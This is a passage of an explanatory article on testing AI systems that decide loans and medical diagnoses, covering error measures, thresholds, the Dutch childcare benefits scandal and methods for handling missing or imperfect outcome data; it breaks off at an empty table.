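# Measuring the safety of AI systems that decide on loans and diagnoses

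## What does it mean to measure the safety of an automated decision?

Lenders and hospitals use software to help decide who gets a loan and which patients have a disease. The software takes information about a case, such as a credit history or an X-ray, and returns a number or a label that a person or another program then acts on. Pre-deployment assessment is the testing and review of such a system for a stated use before it affects real people. Banks, device makers, regulators and auditors all do some version of it. Two competent assessors might reach different verdicts on the same system, and even a verdict they agreed on might not hold once the system was in use.

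These systems are already common. The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed financial firms worldwide and found that 54% were piloting or using AI to model credit risk. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, had 1,614 entries on its list of AI-enabled devices. Radiology accounts for 76% of them, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

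### One loan and one scan

Suppose a couple in the United States applies for a mortgage. Their lender pulls a credit report and submits the application to Desktop Underwriter, a program from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages from lenders. *Enhancing the Credit Risk Assessment to Provide Greater Certainty in Lending* (Schwartz and Threadgill, 2024) lists the program's inputs: the borrowers' finances and credit history, the terms of the loan, the property, and other risk factors. The model combines these into an estimate of the loan's risk (the score), and no single factor determines the result. The program then compares the score with a cut-off (the threshold) and recommends "Approve/Eligible", "Approve/Ineligible" or "Refer with Caution". If the recommendation is "Approve/Eligible", the lender prices the loan and delivers it to Fannie Mae. Otherwise, the lender has to rework the application,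 keep the loan and its risk, or turn the couple down.

Fannie Mae chooses the threshold and has changed it several times. It tightened its recommendations in April 2020, when the pandemic made the economy hard to predict, and again in 2022 and 2023 as the housing market cooled. It then lifted some of those restrictions with a new version of the model. For years, applicants also needed a credit score of at least 620 before the model assessed them. Fannie Mae replaced that requirement from 15 November 2025 with a minimum from its own risk model, according to its *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*.

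In breast screening in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two specialists normally read each woman's mammogram, and a panel arbitrates if they disagree. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that could replace the second specialist. The system scores the images, and a score above the threshold counts as a vote to recall the woman. If the recall stands, she goes to a clinic for more tests, possibly including a biopsy, and nobody knows whether she has cancer until those tests are done.

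The same kind of score can be used to make a different decision. According to Lund University, the score in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, determined how many radiologists would read a scan. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans scored 10 went to two. A low score there meant that a second radiologist didn't read the woman's scan, whereas in the NHS workflow it means she loses one of two votes. An assessor who knows only how well the scores track cancer can't tell which of these effects a low score has.

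### What the systems are and who answers for them

The scorecard, the oldest kind of system in lending, adds up points for a few facts about the applicant, and anyone with the card can redo the sum. A machine-learned classifier learns its own weights and combinations from past cases, so it can use patterns that a scorecard would miss, but its decisions are somewhat harder to follow. Affirm, a company that lends to shoppers at the checkout, now uses a model that learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, as described in PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026). Image models similarly turn the pixels of a medical scan into a score.

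Language models are harder to assess because they take in and produce text, and there may be no score or threshold to inspect. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools now score business borrowers and draft memos for loan committees, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. Few firms let such tools decide alone. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, no more than 9% of firms expected to use AI agents for jobs such as approving customer outcomes, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). In medicine, the FDA was still asking the public in 2026 how it should evaluate devices that use generative AI.

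Organisations often use systems they did not build. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) explains that smaller banks in particular tend to buy from vendors. The vendor Upstart supplies more than 100 banks and credit unions, and says that over 90% of loans go through without human intervention on its side. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of all AI systems but 53% of those that firms rated highly material, and 34% of respondents complained of limited transparency into external systems. A bank that has to defend a refusal may therefore know less about the model than the vendor does.

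### The basic measures

In a group of 1,000 loan applicants, 100 would default if they got the loan. That share, 10%, is the base rate. A model predicts each applicant's risk of default, and the lender flags everyone at or above a threshold. The numbers below are invented, and the middle column is the one to start with.

| | Threshold 8% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would default | 80 | 60 | 30 |
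| Flagged, would repay | 220 | 90 | 20 |
| Not flagged, would default | 20 | 40 | 70 |
| Not flagged, would repay | 680 | 810 | 880 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Specificity | 76% | 90% | 98% |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all cases classified correctly | 76% | 87% | 91% |

At a threshold of 20%, the system flags 150 people. Sensitivity is the share of would-be defaulters it flags, 60 out of 100. Specificity is the share of good borrowers it does not flag, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who would default, 60 out of 150, or 40%. Most of the people the system flags would have repaid, even though its specificity sounds high, because there are nine times as many good borrowers as defaulters.

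Lowering the threshold catches more defaulters but also flags many more good borrowers. The bottom row shows why plain accuracy is a poor way to judge such a system. Accuracy is highest at the 40% threshold, where the system misses 70 of the 100 defaulters. A system that flagged no one would be 90% accurate, better than the 87% in the middle column.

The gap between specificity and predictive value widens when the outcome is rarer. In the large retrospective part of the study by Kelly and colleagues, 1.7% of the women had a cancer that was found within 39 months. The AI's specificity was 94%, better than the loan model's. It recalled about 65 women in every 1,000, and about 9 of those had cancer, so its predictive value was roughly 14%. The first human reader's predictive value was about the same.

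Two further measures, AUC and calibration, describe the scores themselves and don't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The loan model above has an AUC of about 0.82, counting applicants in the same score band as ties. Calibration is how closely predicted rates match observed rates. They roughly match in two of the loan model's score bands. Of the 100 applicants scored between 20% and 40%, 30 would default, and of the 700 scored below 8%, 20 would.

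A model can be well calibrated without ranking people well by risk, and vice versa. If 100 of 1,000 loan applicants default, a model that gives every applicant a 10% risk is calibrated but useless for telling them apart. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the opposite case, using ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the ranking, but surgeons who followed the new probabilities would withhold advanced surgery from women who almost certainly had cancer.

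Lenders use the same two ideas under other names. Schwartz and Threadgill sort Fannie Mae's metrics into "rank-order performance", which corresponds to AUC, and "accuracy", which here means something close to calibration, not the share of correct decisions. For the new version, they report a 14% relative gain on the main ranking metric and a roughly 4.5-fold improvement on the main accuracy metric. They don't name either metric or give a starting value, so an outsider can tell that the model improved but not how good it is.

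In the NHS study, the AI's ranking was good but its threshold was too low. At first deployment the AI marked 11.3% of women for recall at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The researchers had set the threshold on scans from 2016, and the women and scans were different in 2023. After they raised it, the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, though some of that drop may be chance, since the mix of women varied a lot from week to week. The AUC was 0.98 in both the retrospective data and deployment, so an assessor who looked only at the AUC would have seen no problem. The error harmed no women because this was a silent deployment, in which the AI's output did not affect care.

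### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

A false alarm in lending occurs when a lender refuses someone who would have repaid. That person goes without a home or a car, or pays more to borrow elsewhere, while the lender loses only the profit on one loan. A miss is a loan that the borrower can't repay. The lender loses money, and the borrower is left with the debt and a damaged credit record. Because the lender sets the threshold, it will certainly count its own losses, but the refused applicant's loss is counted only if the law requires it or an assessor includes it.

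In screening, the two kinds of error harm different patients. A missed cancer may surface between screening rounds, as an "interval" cancer, when treatment may be less effective. Low specificity means more false positives, which bring anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme. The screening service also pays for each extra clinic visit.

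Any threshold implies a judgment about how bad one error is compared with the other. Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. For a case with probability *p* of having the outcome, the expected harm is *p* × *k* if it is left unflagged and 1 − *p* if it is flagged. Flagging is therefore better when *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*). A lender that refuses applicants whose probability of default is above 20% is acting as if one bad loan were as bad as four refused good borrowers.

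Van Calster and colleagues do this calculation for ADNEX, where the decision is between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is to choose advanced surgery at a 10% risk of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer properly treated. But when they asked clinicians in different countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer, while one who chooses 40% accepts one and a half. Specialists considering the same model and the same disease therefore differ by a factor of more than twelve in how many unnecessary operations they would accept to treat one cancer.

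That disagreement can change whether a system looks worth using. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, each weighted by its harm relative to a miss. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive (*k* = 4), the middle column of the table gives 60 − 90/4 = 37.5, which is equivalent to preventing 37.5 defaults per 1,000 applicants without refusing any good borrowers. The system looks worth using, since flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores 100 − 900/4 = −125. An assessor who thinks that refusing a good borrower is just as bad as making a bad loan sets *k* = 1 and gets 60 − 90 = −30 from the same 150 flags. On that view, the lender would do better to switch the system off, or at least to raise the threshold.

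This is why Van Calster and colleagues hold that good discrimination and calibration alone can't justify using a model, and that no AUC value shows that a model is useful. A claim that a system is safe is about a particular use, defined by the people it assesses, the threshold it applies, the action taken on a flag, and the consequences when the flag is wrong. The claim also depends on how the errors are distributed across groups, so evaluators need to measure unequal treatment as well as totals.

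### What "consistent" can mean

People often call a system consistent when it gives the same case the same decision. A scorecard passes this test trivially, but a language model may not. Its flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes on a second run or after an irrelevant edit. Software updates can change the decisions of even image models. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one mammography product and found that the newer gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older to 87.1%. This is an improvement, but under a rule like MASAI's, some women would get one reader or two depending on which version the clinic had installed.

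A measurement can also be consistent, in that a given score or error rate means the same thing across groups and places. In the retrospective NHS data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model. A hospital that bought new scanners could not assume that the recall rate would stay the same under the old threshold.

Assessors can also disagree about a system's safety even when the system is perfectly stable and they all calculate correctly. Kelly and colleagues report two sensitivities for the same AI at the same threshold. Its sensitivity is 91% if only the cancers that screening found at the time are counted, and 54% if cancers that appeared between screening rounds or at the next round are included. The first human reader's sensitivity on the second count is 44%. A regulator who required 90% would approve the system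 on the first count and reject it on the second, while one who required only that it match a human reader could approve it on the second as well.

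## Why assess a system before use instead of correcting its mistakes afterwards?

Releasing a system with faults and fixing them as complaints come in, as makers of ordinary software often do, works badly when the system decides on loans and diagnoses. An error repeats in every similar case, some of the harm is permanent, the people harmed often can't see what went wrong, and the evidence arrives late.

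Suppose a lender has 200 loan officers who each decide 250 applications a month, and one of them underrates income from self-employment. That mistake affects at most 250 people a month. If a model replaces the officers and has the same fault, it affects every self-employed person among 50,000 monthly applicants. Applying to another lender may not help, because many lenders buy the same model. A model is easier to correct than 200 people, but somebody has to discover the fault first.

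Mistakes often go unnoticed. A refused loan applicant can't tell from one refusal whether thousands of similar people were refused for the same bad reason. A woman whose scan was wrongly cleared has no reason to complain until she has symptoms. Hospitals can miss faults too. Hundreds in the US had the Epic sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers found that it missed most cases at the hospital they studied. Even when an error is found, fixing the software may not help the people already harmed. A lender can reopen an application, but someone else may already have bought the house the applicant wanted.

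### A year of decisions before the first results

Suppose a lender uses a new model to decide 50,000 loan applications a month and counts a loan as bad if the borrower defaults within 12 months. By the time its first loans under the model are 12 months old, the lender has made 12 × 50,000 = 600,000 decisions with it. The lender makes another 50,000 while the rest of the first month's loans reach that age.

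The invented loan model from the previous section shows what could go wrong in that year. At its intended threshold of 20%, it refuses 90 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants, or 54,000 over 600,000 decisions. If someone set the threshold at 8% by mistake, the model would refuse 220 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants, or 132,000 in total, which is 78,000 more than the lender intended.

The lender could not detect this mistake from the default data, even once the data arrived. Refused applicants never get the loan, so nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. The lender sees only how its approved borrowers do, and their default rate falls from 4.7% (40 of 850) to 2.9% (20 of 700). A manager who looked only at defaults would think the new model was doing better than planned.

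This fault would show up in the overall refusal rate, which would double from 15% to 30%, and someone should notice that within a week. A fault confined to a small group, such as the self-employed, would barely change that rate. Monitoring after launch is good at catching large, sudden faults, so the case for assessing a system before use is stronger for small or slow ones.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

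The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and works out the exact entitlement later. About 583,000 households received this benefit in 2020, according to the Dutch data protection authority's report *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013 the tax administration's benefits office used a "risk classification model" to pick out applications likely to contain errors.

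The authority's later fining decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), describes a self-learning algorithm that used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Between March 2016 and October 2018, this indicator made non-Dutch applicants who also matched other indicators more likely to face a manual check. The minister of finance said that the office had added the indicator because of what earlier inspections had found, and conceded that the indicator lacked a proper, objective basis. If inspectors had checked foreigners more closely in those earlier inspections, the model would have learned where inspectors had looked as well as where the errors were.

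Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the Dutch tax office suspended a family's childcare benefits as soon as its risk model selected the family. A civil servant then investigated, but could not see why the risk score was high. Officials asked parents for more proof of entitlement but often refused to tell them what was missing. The wider scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and some ended up in debt or lost their homes. People with low incomes or an immigrant background suffered disproportionately. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

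The data protection authority received a tip about nationality in April 2017, and the scandal became public in 2018. The authority published its findings in July 2020, seven years after the model came into use and more than four years after the nationality violation it identified had begun. The cabinet fell in January 2021. That November, the authority fined the minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality data, only one of which was in the model.

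Several official bodies investigated, and most of their findings concern the office's conduct more than the algorithm. One finding is about a different system, a fraud blacklist that the authority dealt with separately (EDPB, *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, 2022).

| Official finding | Body and date | About the risk model? |
|---|---|---|
| The office treated families with disproportionate harshness | National Ombudsman, 2017 | No |
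| The office knowingly overstepped the limits of enforcement | Advisory committee on benefits, 2019–2020 | No |
| The office used nationality in the model | Central government auditor, 2020 | Yes, in part |
| Using nationality to assess risk and search for organised fraud was unlawful and discriminatory | Data protection authority, 2020 | Yes, in part |
| Parents suffered an unprecedented injustice | Parliamentary committee, 2020 | Enforcement as a whole |
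| The fraud blacklist broke data protection law | Data protection authority, 2022 | No |

Much of the damage came from rules that applied whether a person or the model had selected the family. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid. If the office labelled someone a fraudster and they owed more than €3,000, it automatically treated them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and they lost the right to repay in instalments. Amnesty International dates the harsh approach to 2011, two years before the model was introduced, and does not attribute all the harm to the model.

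The case therefore supports assessing a system before use, but with more than an accuracy test. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have questioned the citizenship indicator before it affected any family. Amnesty found that the tax authorities had not assessed human rights risks before using the model. But a perfectly accurate model that ignored nationality would still have sent parents with a missing signature into the same process. To catch that problem, an assessor would have had to examine what happened to people after the model flagged them.

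Correcting discriminatory algorithms after they are in use has been slow in the Netherlands, even after a scandal involving them brought down the government. The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

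### What waiting costs

Holding a system back also harms people, because humans keep making the decisions in the meantime, and they make mistakes and discriminate too. The AI in the NHS breast-screening study caught more cancers than the first human reader when cancers diagnosed later were included, and in the MASAI trial, screening with AI support found more cancers than standard double reading. If a system like that is ready and an assessment takes another year, the delay will harm some women.

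For a rough comparison using the lending example, suppose a sound new model would refuse 10 fewer good borrowers per 1,000 applications than the current process, with no extra defaults. A six-month assessment would cover 300,000 applications, so 3,000 good borrowers would be refused loans that the new model would have approved. Skipping the assessment risks 78,000 extra refusals from the faulty threshold. If *p* is the chance of that fault, and the assessment would certainly catch it, waiting is worthwhile when 78,000 × *p* is greater than 3,000 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4%. If the new model would refuse 50 fewer good borrowers per 1,000, *p* would have to be above about 16%.

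These numbers are invented to illustrate the disagreement. Someone who thinks the current process is bad and serious faults are rare should want a short assessment. As a compromise, the lender could run the model silently alongside its existing process, as the NHS researchers did, or use it for 1% of applicants, which would cut the number of decisions it affects in the first year from 600,000 to 6,000.

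*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known comparison of conventional and algorithmic lenders in the US mortgage market. It covers loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). Lenders bear little of the default risk on these loans, so creditworthiness is a weak justification for charging equally risky borrowers different rates. Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly more, which cost them over $450 million a year in total.

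FinTech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms, did no better on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their disparities were smaller only on FHA loans issued from 2009 to 2015 and on FHA refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The study's 2019 draft put the total cost at $765 million and reported that FinTech algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. Anyone who quotes the 40% figure as a general fact about algorithms is relying on a claim dropped from the published abstract.

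Other economists doubt that the price gap is as large as it looks. *Economists Say Mortgage Discrimination is Overblown* (Hollier, 2020) reports a Federal Reserve analysis in which Black and Hispanic borrowers paid rates 2 to 3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) higher than white borrowers. But they also paid fewer "points", the upfront fees that buy a lower rate, and this offset the difference.

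Human lenders look better in recent evidence on approvals than they did in the 1990s. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) uses confidential data on mortgage applications, with details in a 2024 working paper. Lenders turned down about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. After accounting for credit scores, debts, the automated recommendation and other risk factors, the economists found an unexplained gap of 2 percentage points for Black applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic and Asian applicants. A landmark study of lending in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants.

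Even the remaining gap may overstate unequal treatment. It was close to zero at the most lenient lenders and larger at strict ones, as would be expected if lenders were responding to risks missing from the data, such as low savings. Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that FinTech lenders did better. They also point out that Bartlett and colleagues' separate estimate of a 7 to 10 point gap in refusals did not account for applicants' credit scores.

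The two groups partly measure different things. Bhutta and colleagues ask whether lenders treat applicants with the same risk factors differently because of race. They set aside whether the risk factors themselves reflect earlier discrimination, and whether a neutral rule does disproportionate harm. Bartlett and colleagues study something closer to that last question, so a lender could pass the first group's test and still fail theirs.

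A purely human baseline is also hard to find in this market. The lenders in the 2025 study already had a recommendation from an automated system that could not use race, and they sometimes overrode it with stricter standards of their own. A finding that they discriminate little therefore applies to people working with an algorithm under heavy legal scrutiny. An assessor can't infer from it how the same people would decide alone, or how the algorithm would perform without them.

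In 2013 the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) required human underwriters to review applicants with credit scores below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. In August 2016 it let software approve them directly. Lending to this group then grew substantially, with little change in delinquency. National Mortgage News' *Lower FICOs, higher DTIs prompt a change in FHA loan underwriting* reports that the FHA later brought back manual review for some of these loans because a growing share of the loans it insured had low scores, high debts or both. That trend is a reason to worry about the FHA's total risk, but it is weaker evidence that the software was approving the wrong people. The change also disadvantaged the applicants who lost automatic approval.

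### Decisions that perhaps nobody should automate

Both sides of that argument assume that a good enough system should eventually be used. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) rejects this assumption for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. It argues that these systems share flaws that better engineering won't reliably remove, so high accuracy on a test can't make their decisions legitimate.

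One of these flaws is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a borrower will default at 15% interest without showing whether the same borrower would have repaid at 9%. Another is that the outcome in the data may be a poor measure of what matters, as when an agency wants to find fraud but trains its model on paperwork errors. The paper also argues that many social outcomes are hard to predict, and that giving people a real chance to contest decisions removes much of the efficiency that justified automation.

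This criticism applies fully to loan decisions but mostly not to reading mammograms, because the cancer is either there or not when the machine takes the image. A system that estimated a healthy woman's risk of cancer over the next ten years, and used that estimate to ration screening, would be much more like lending.

If a decision isn't automated, a person still has to make the prediction. A loan officer who turns someone down is guessing whether that person would repay, usually without recording how. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. Critics of automation therefore need to name the alternative they prefer and show that it treats people better.

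A benefits office doesn't have to predict who will make a mistake. It could check applications at random or remind every parent about the signature. The Dutch data protection authority found that the Dutch benefits office had not needed nationality in its model, because a less intrusive method was available. A lender, however, can hardly avoid judging whether a borrower will repay. The objection to prediction therefore seems considerably stronger for fraud profiling than for credit scoring, though even a lender could replace some predictions with a published rule on affordability.

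Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer a way to make this dispute part of the assessment. They borrow the idea of validity from the social sciences, where it concerns whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and use it to develop questions for people to discuss and document when deciding whether to build a tool at all. An assessor who starts with these questions can reject a system before anyone calculates its AUC. Two assessors may still disagree about whether default is the right thing to predict, but their disagreement will be documented.

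### What "verifiable" adds to "tested"

A system is tested if someone has run it on cases and reported the results. A claim about the system is verifiable if someone else can use evidence available to them to check that the claim is true of the system in use.

In July 2017 the Dutch tax administration told the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in writing that it did not use nationality to select applicants for childcare benefits for extra checks, although it was doing so at the time. The director of the benefits office corrected the statement only in April 2019. To establish the facts, the authority made four written demands for information, visited the office twice, interviewed current and former staff and inspected the systems. A regulator with fewer powers or less persistence would have had only the tax administration's false statement to rely on.

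*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes that no high-risk system should run without a certificate tied to a fixed set of evidence. Each document gets a timestamp and a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An outsider can recompute the hashes to confirm that the evidence is the same as what the certifier saw. The certifier can revoke the certificate after an incident or if the system changes.

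This is one researcher's design, and its scoring needs work. It approves a system when its scores for risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability all reach a minimum. But it defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so, read literally, a more dangerous system would pass on risk more easily. The evidence file is more useful because it would stop a vendor from quietly replacing a bad test result. But a hash shows only that a document hasn't changed. The tax administration's letter of July 2017 would have passed that check, and an outsider would still have needed the model's list of inputs to discover that the letter was false.

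## How can accuracy be measured when the true outcome is missing or wrong?

Sensitivity, specificity and calibration all compare a system's output with the true outcome. For loans and diagnoses, some of those outcomes are usually missing. Nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and few patients with a normal scan have a biopsy. An assessor has to leave such cases out or guess their outcomes, and either choice can make a poor system look good.

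### Refused applicants

Suppose a lender approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800 default. The default rate among borrowers is 5%, but the rate among all applicants depends on what the 200 refused applicants would have done. If all of them would have repaid, the rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. If all would have defaulted, it is 240/1,000, or 24%. The lender's records are consistent with any rate in that range. This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are known only for the people selected by an earlier decision.

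The accuracy of the lender's decisions is even less certain. If *d* of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the lender's sensitivity is *d*/(*d* + 40), which could be from 0% to 83%. Its specificity is 760/(960 − *d*), which could be from 79% to 100%. It is reasonable to assume that the refused applicants were at least as risky as the approved ones, but this narrows the ranges only a little. It means *d* is at least 10, which raises the lowest possible default rate from 4% to 5%.

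When a new model would refuse someone whom loan officers approved, the lender can use its old repayment records to check which decision was right, but it has no such records for people the officers refused and the model would approve. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans.

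Suppose the new model would also approve 800 people: 750 whom the lender approved, of whom 30 defaulted, and 50 whom the lender refused. Because nobody knows whether those 50 would have repaid, the model's default rate could be anywhere from 3.75% (30/800) to 10% (80/800), compared with the current 5%. Old records can therefore fully test a model that only refuses more people, but they can't settle a vendor's claim that its model safely approves people whom others turn down.

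Many lenders test their models only on approved loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) checked the effect of this in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, using rare data from Monedo, a lender where three of them had worked. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Of these loans, 66% went bad (missed payments for at least three months in a row), compared with 39% of the loans it approved in the normal way. Estimates of a model's AUC from normally approved loans were off by about 0.12, compared with an AUC of about 0.80 on the random sample. In a simulation, a test on approved loans predicted that 1.4% of new loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

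Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls learning only from accepted people a "naive solution", because each model determines whose outcomes the next one can learn from. If a model wrongly refuses all applicants of some kind, the lender never collects the repayments that would show the mistake.

### What each remedy assumes

Reject inference means filling in outcomes for refused applicants. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters. In the Monedo test, this cut the AUC from 0.80 to 0.67, since many of them would have repaid. Another version trains a model on approved borrowers and uses its scores to label refused applicants. "Parcelling" sorts refused applicants into score bands and gives each band a default rate, usually higher than that of approved borrowers in the same band, by a margin the analyst chooses.

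Most of these methods assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that among applicants with the same recorded details, those refused would have defaulted as often as those approved. This is reasonable if a scorecard makes every decision and the lender has kept all its inputs. It fails if a loan officer turns people down for something that isn't in the data, such as a court judgment over a debt. A method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979 models approval and default together to allow for unrecorded reasons, but it depends on assumptions about how those reasons are distributed.

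The gains are small. In the Monedo test, Heckman's method raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.803, and a new method from Kozodoi and colleagues, which labels only refused applicants who are neither too different from approved ones nor too similar to them, reached 0.817. Kozodoi and colleagues made a much larger improvement by changing how they tested the model. They took each refused applicant's probability of default from an existing score, drew a random outcome with that probability, calculated the AUC across all applicants, and averaged the results over many draws. This cut the error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. The method relies on the existing scores being roughly right about refused applicants, though in simulations using even badly corrupted scores was better than ignoring those applicants.

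Statistical adjustment cannot create evidence about people a lender never approves. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. The second assumption fails for a lender with a strict minimum credit score of 620, which has no borrowers at 600 to learn from. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) covers cases where unrecorded factors influenced approvals. It gives a range for a model's accuracy, which is less convenient for a lender than a single figure but a more honest account of what is known.

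Credit bureaus can supply some of the missing outcomes, because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere and the bureau records whether they repay. Suppose 120 of the 200 do so and 18 of them default. The default rate among all applicants must then be between 5.8% and 13.8%, provided that those 120 would have repaid or defaulted on the original loan as they did on the other one. That is doubtful if the other loan was much smaller or cheaper. The outcomes for the 80 people who did not borrow elsewhere are still missing, and these people are probably riskier than the rest. Some lenders use the bureau's credit score as a substitute for the outcome. This did not improve the model in the Monedo test.

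The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. If it approves 50 of the 200 and 15 default, the best estimate is that 60 of the 200 would have defaulted, which makes the overall default rate 10%, subject to sampling error. This works whatever the reasons for refusal, as long as the sample is random and the loans are on normal terms. But it is expensive. Monedo's random sample contained roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. A mortgage lender could hardly afford such losses, and defaulting also harms the borrowers.

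A cheaper approach uses the fact that some loan officers are stricter than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) developed it for bail decisions by judges. Suppose two officers are each randomly assigned 1,000 applicants. The strict officer approves 800, of whom 40 default, and the lenient one approves 900, of whom 70 default. If all the strict officer's applicants had received loans, between 4% and 24% would have defaulted, depending on how many of the 200 rejected applicants would have repaid. The lenient officer rejected only 100, so the same calculation gives 7% to 17%. Because the two groups are alike apart from chance, this narrower range applies to both.

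To compare a model with the strict officer, an assessor takes the lenient officer's 900 borrowers and removes the 100 whom the model scores as riskiest. If 35 of the remaining 800 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate. This procedure, called contraction, fails if managers send difficult applications to particular officers. It also can't test a model that approves more people than the most lenient officer, or show whether the 100 applicants the lenient officer refused would have repaid. D'Amour describes later work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gets tighter bounds by combining the records of both kinds of decision-maker.

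*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that some researchers have assumed that anyone whom several decision-makers all reject would have had the bad outcome. This assumption is risky in lending because lenders who buy the same credit score will tend to agree about an applicant even when the score is wrong.

### When the truth is an expert's opinion

In diagnosis, the assessor checks the system against a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of the patient's true condition. This standard is sometimes a laboratory result, but often it is a specialist's reading of a scan, and specialists make mistakes and disagree.

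Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. Experts find 80 of them and wrongly diagnose 45 of the 900 healthy patients. A perfect AI would flag the 100 who are ill, but these include only 80 of the 125 patients the experts diagnosed, and 20 of the 875 they cleared. Measured against the experts, its sensitivity would appear to be 64% and its specificity 98%. An AI that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100% on both. An imperfect reference therefore makes a system look worse than it is if the system's errors are independent of the experts' errors, and better if they are the same.

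Experts and an AI are likely to make the same errors when they look at the same image. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the reference was a person's reading of the same image the AI had used. When researchers checked images against tissue from human jaws, single digital X-rays had revealed only 27% of the diseased roots, while a three-dimensional scan had revealed 89%. In a similar experiment on dogs, ordinary X-rays revealed 77%. An AI that agreed perfectly with dentists' readings of the same X-rays would have a reported sensitivity of 100%, even if it missed most of the diseased roots.

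When experts disagree about a scan, researchers often use the majority vote as the label, which hides how uncertain the label was. If they drop the disputed scans instead, sensitivity and specificity both tend to rise, because those scans are probably difficult for the AI as well.

### Biopsies only for suspicious cases

A biopsy gives a better answer, but doctors don't perform one on every patient. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) uses an invented screening programme with 500 patients to show the consequences of this selective testing.

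| | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found none | No biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
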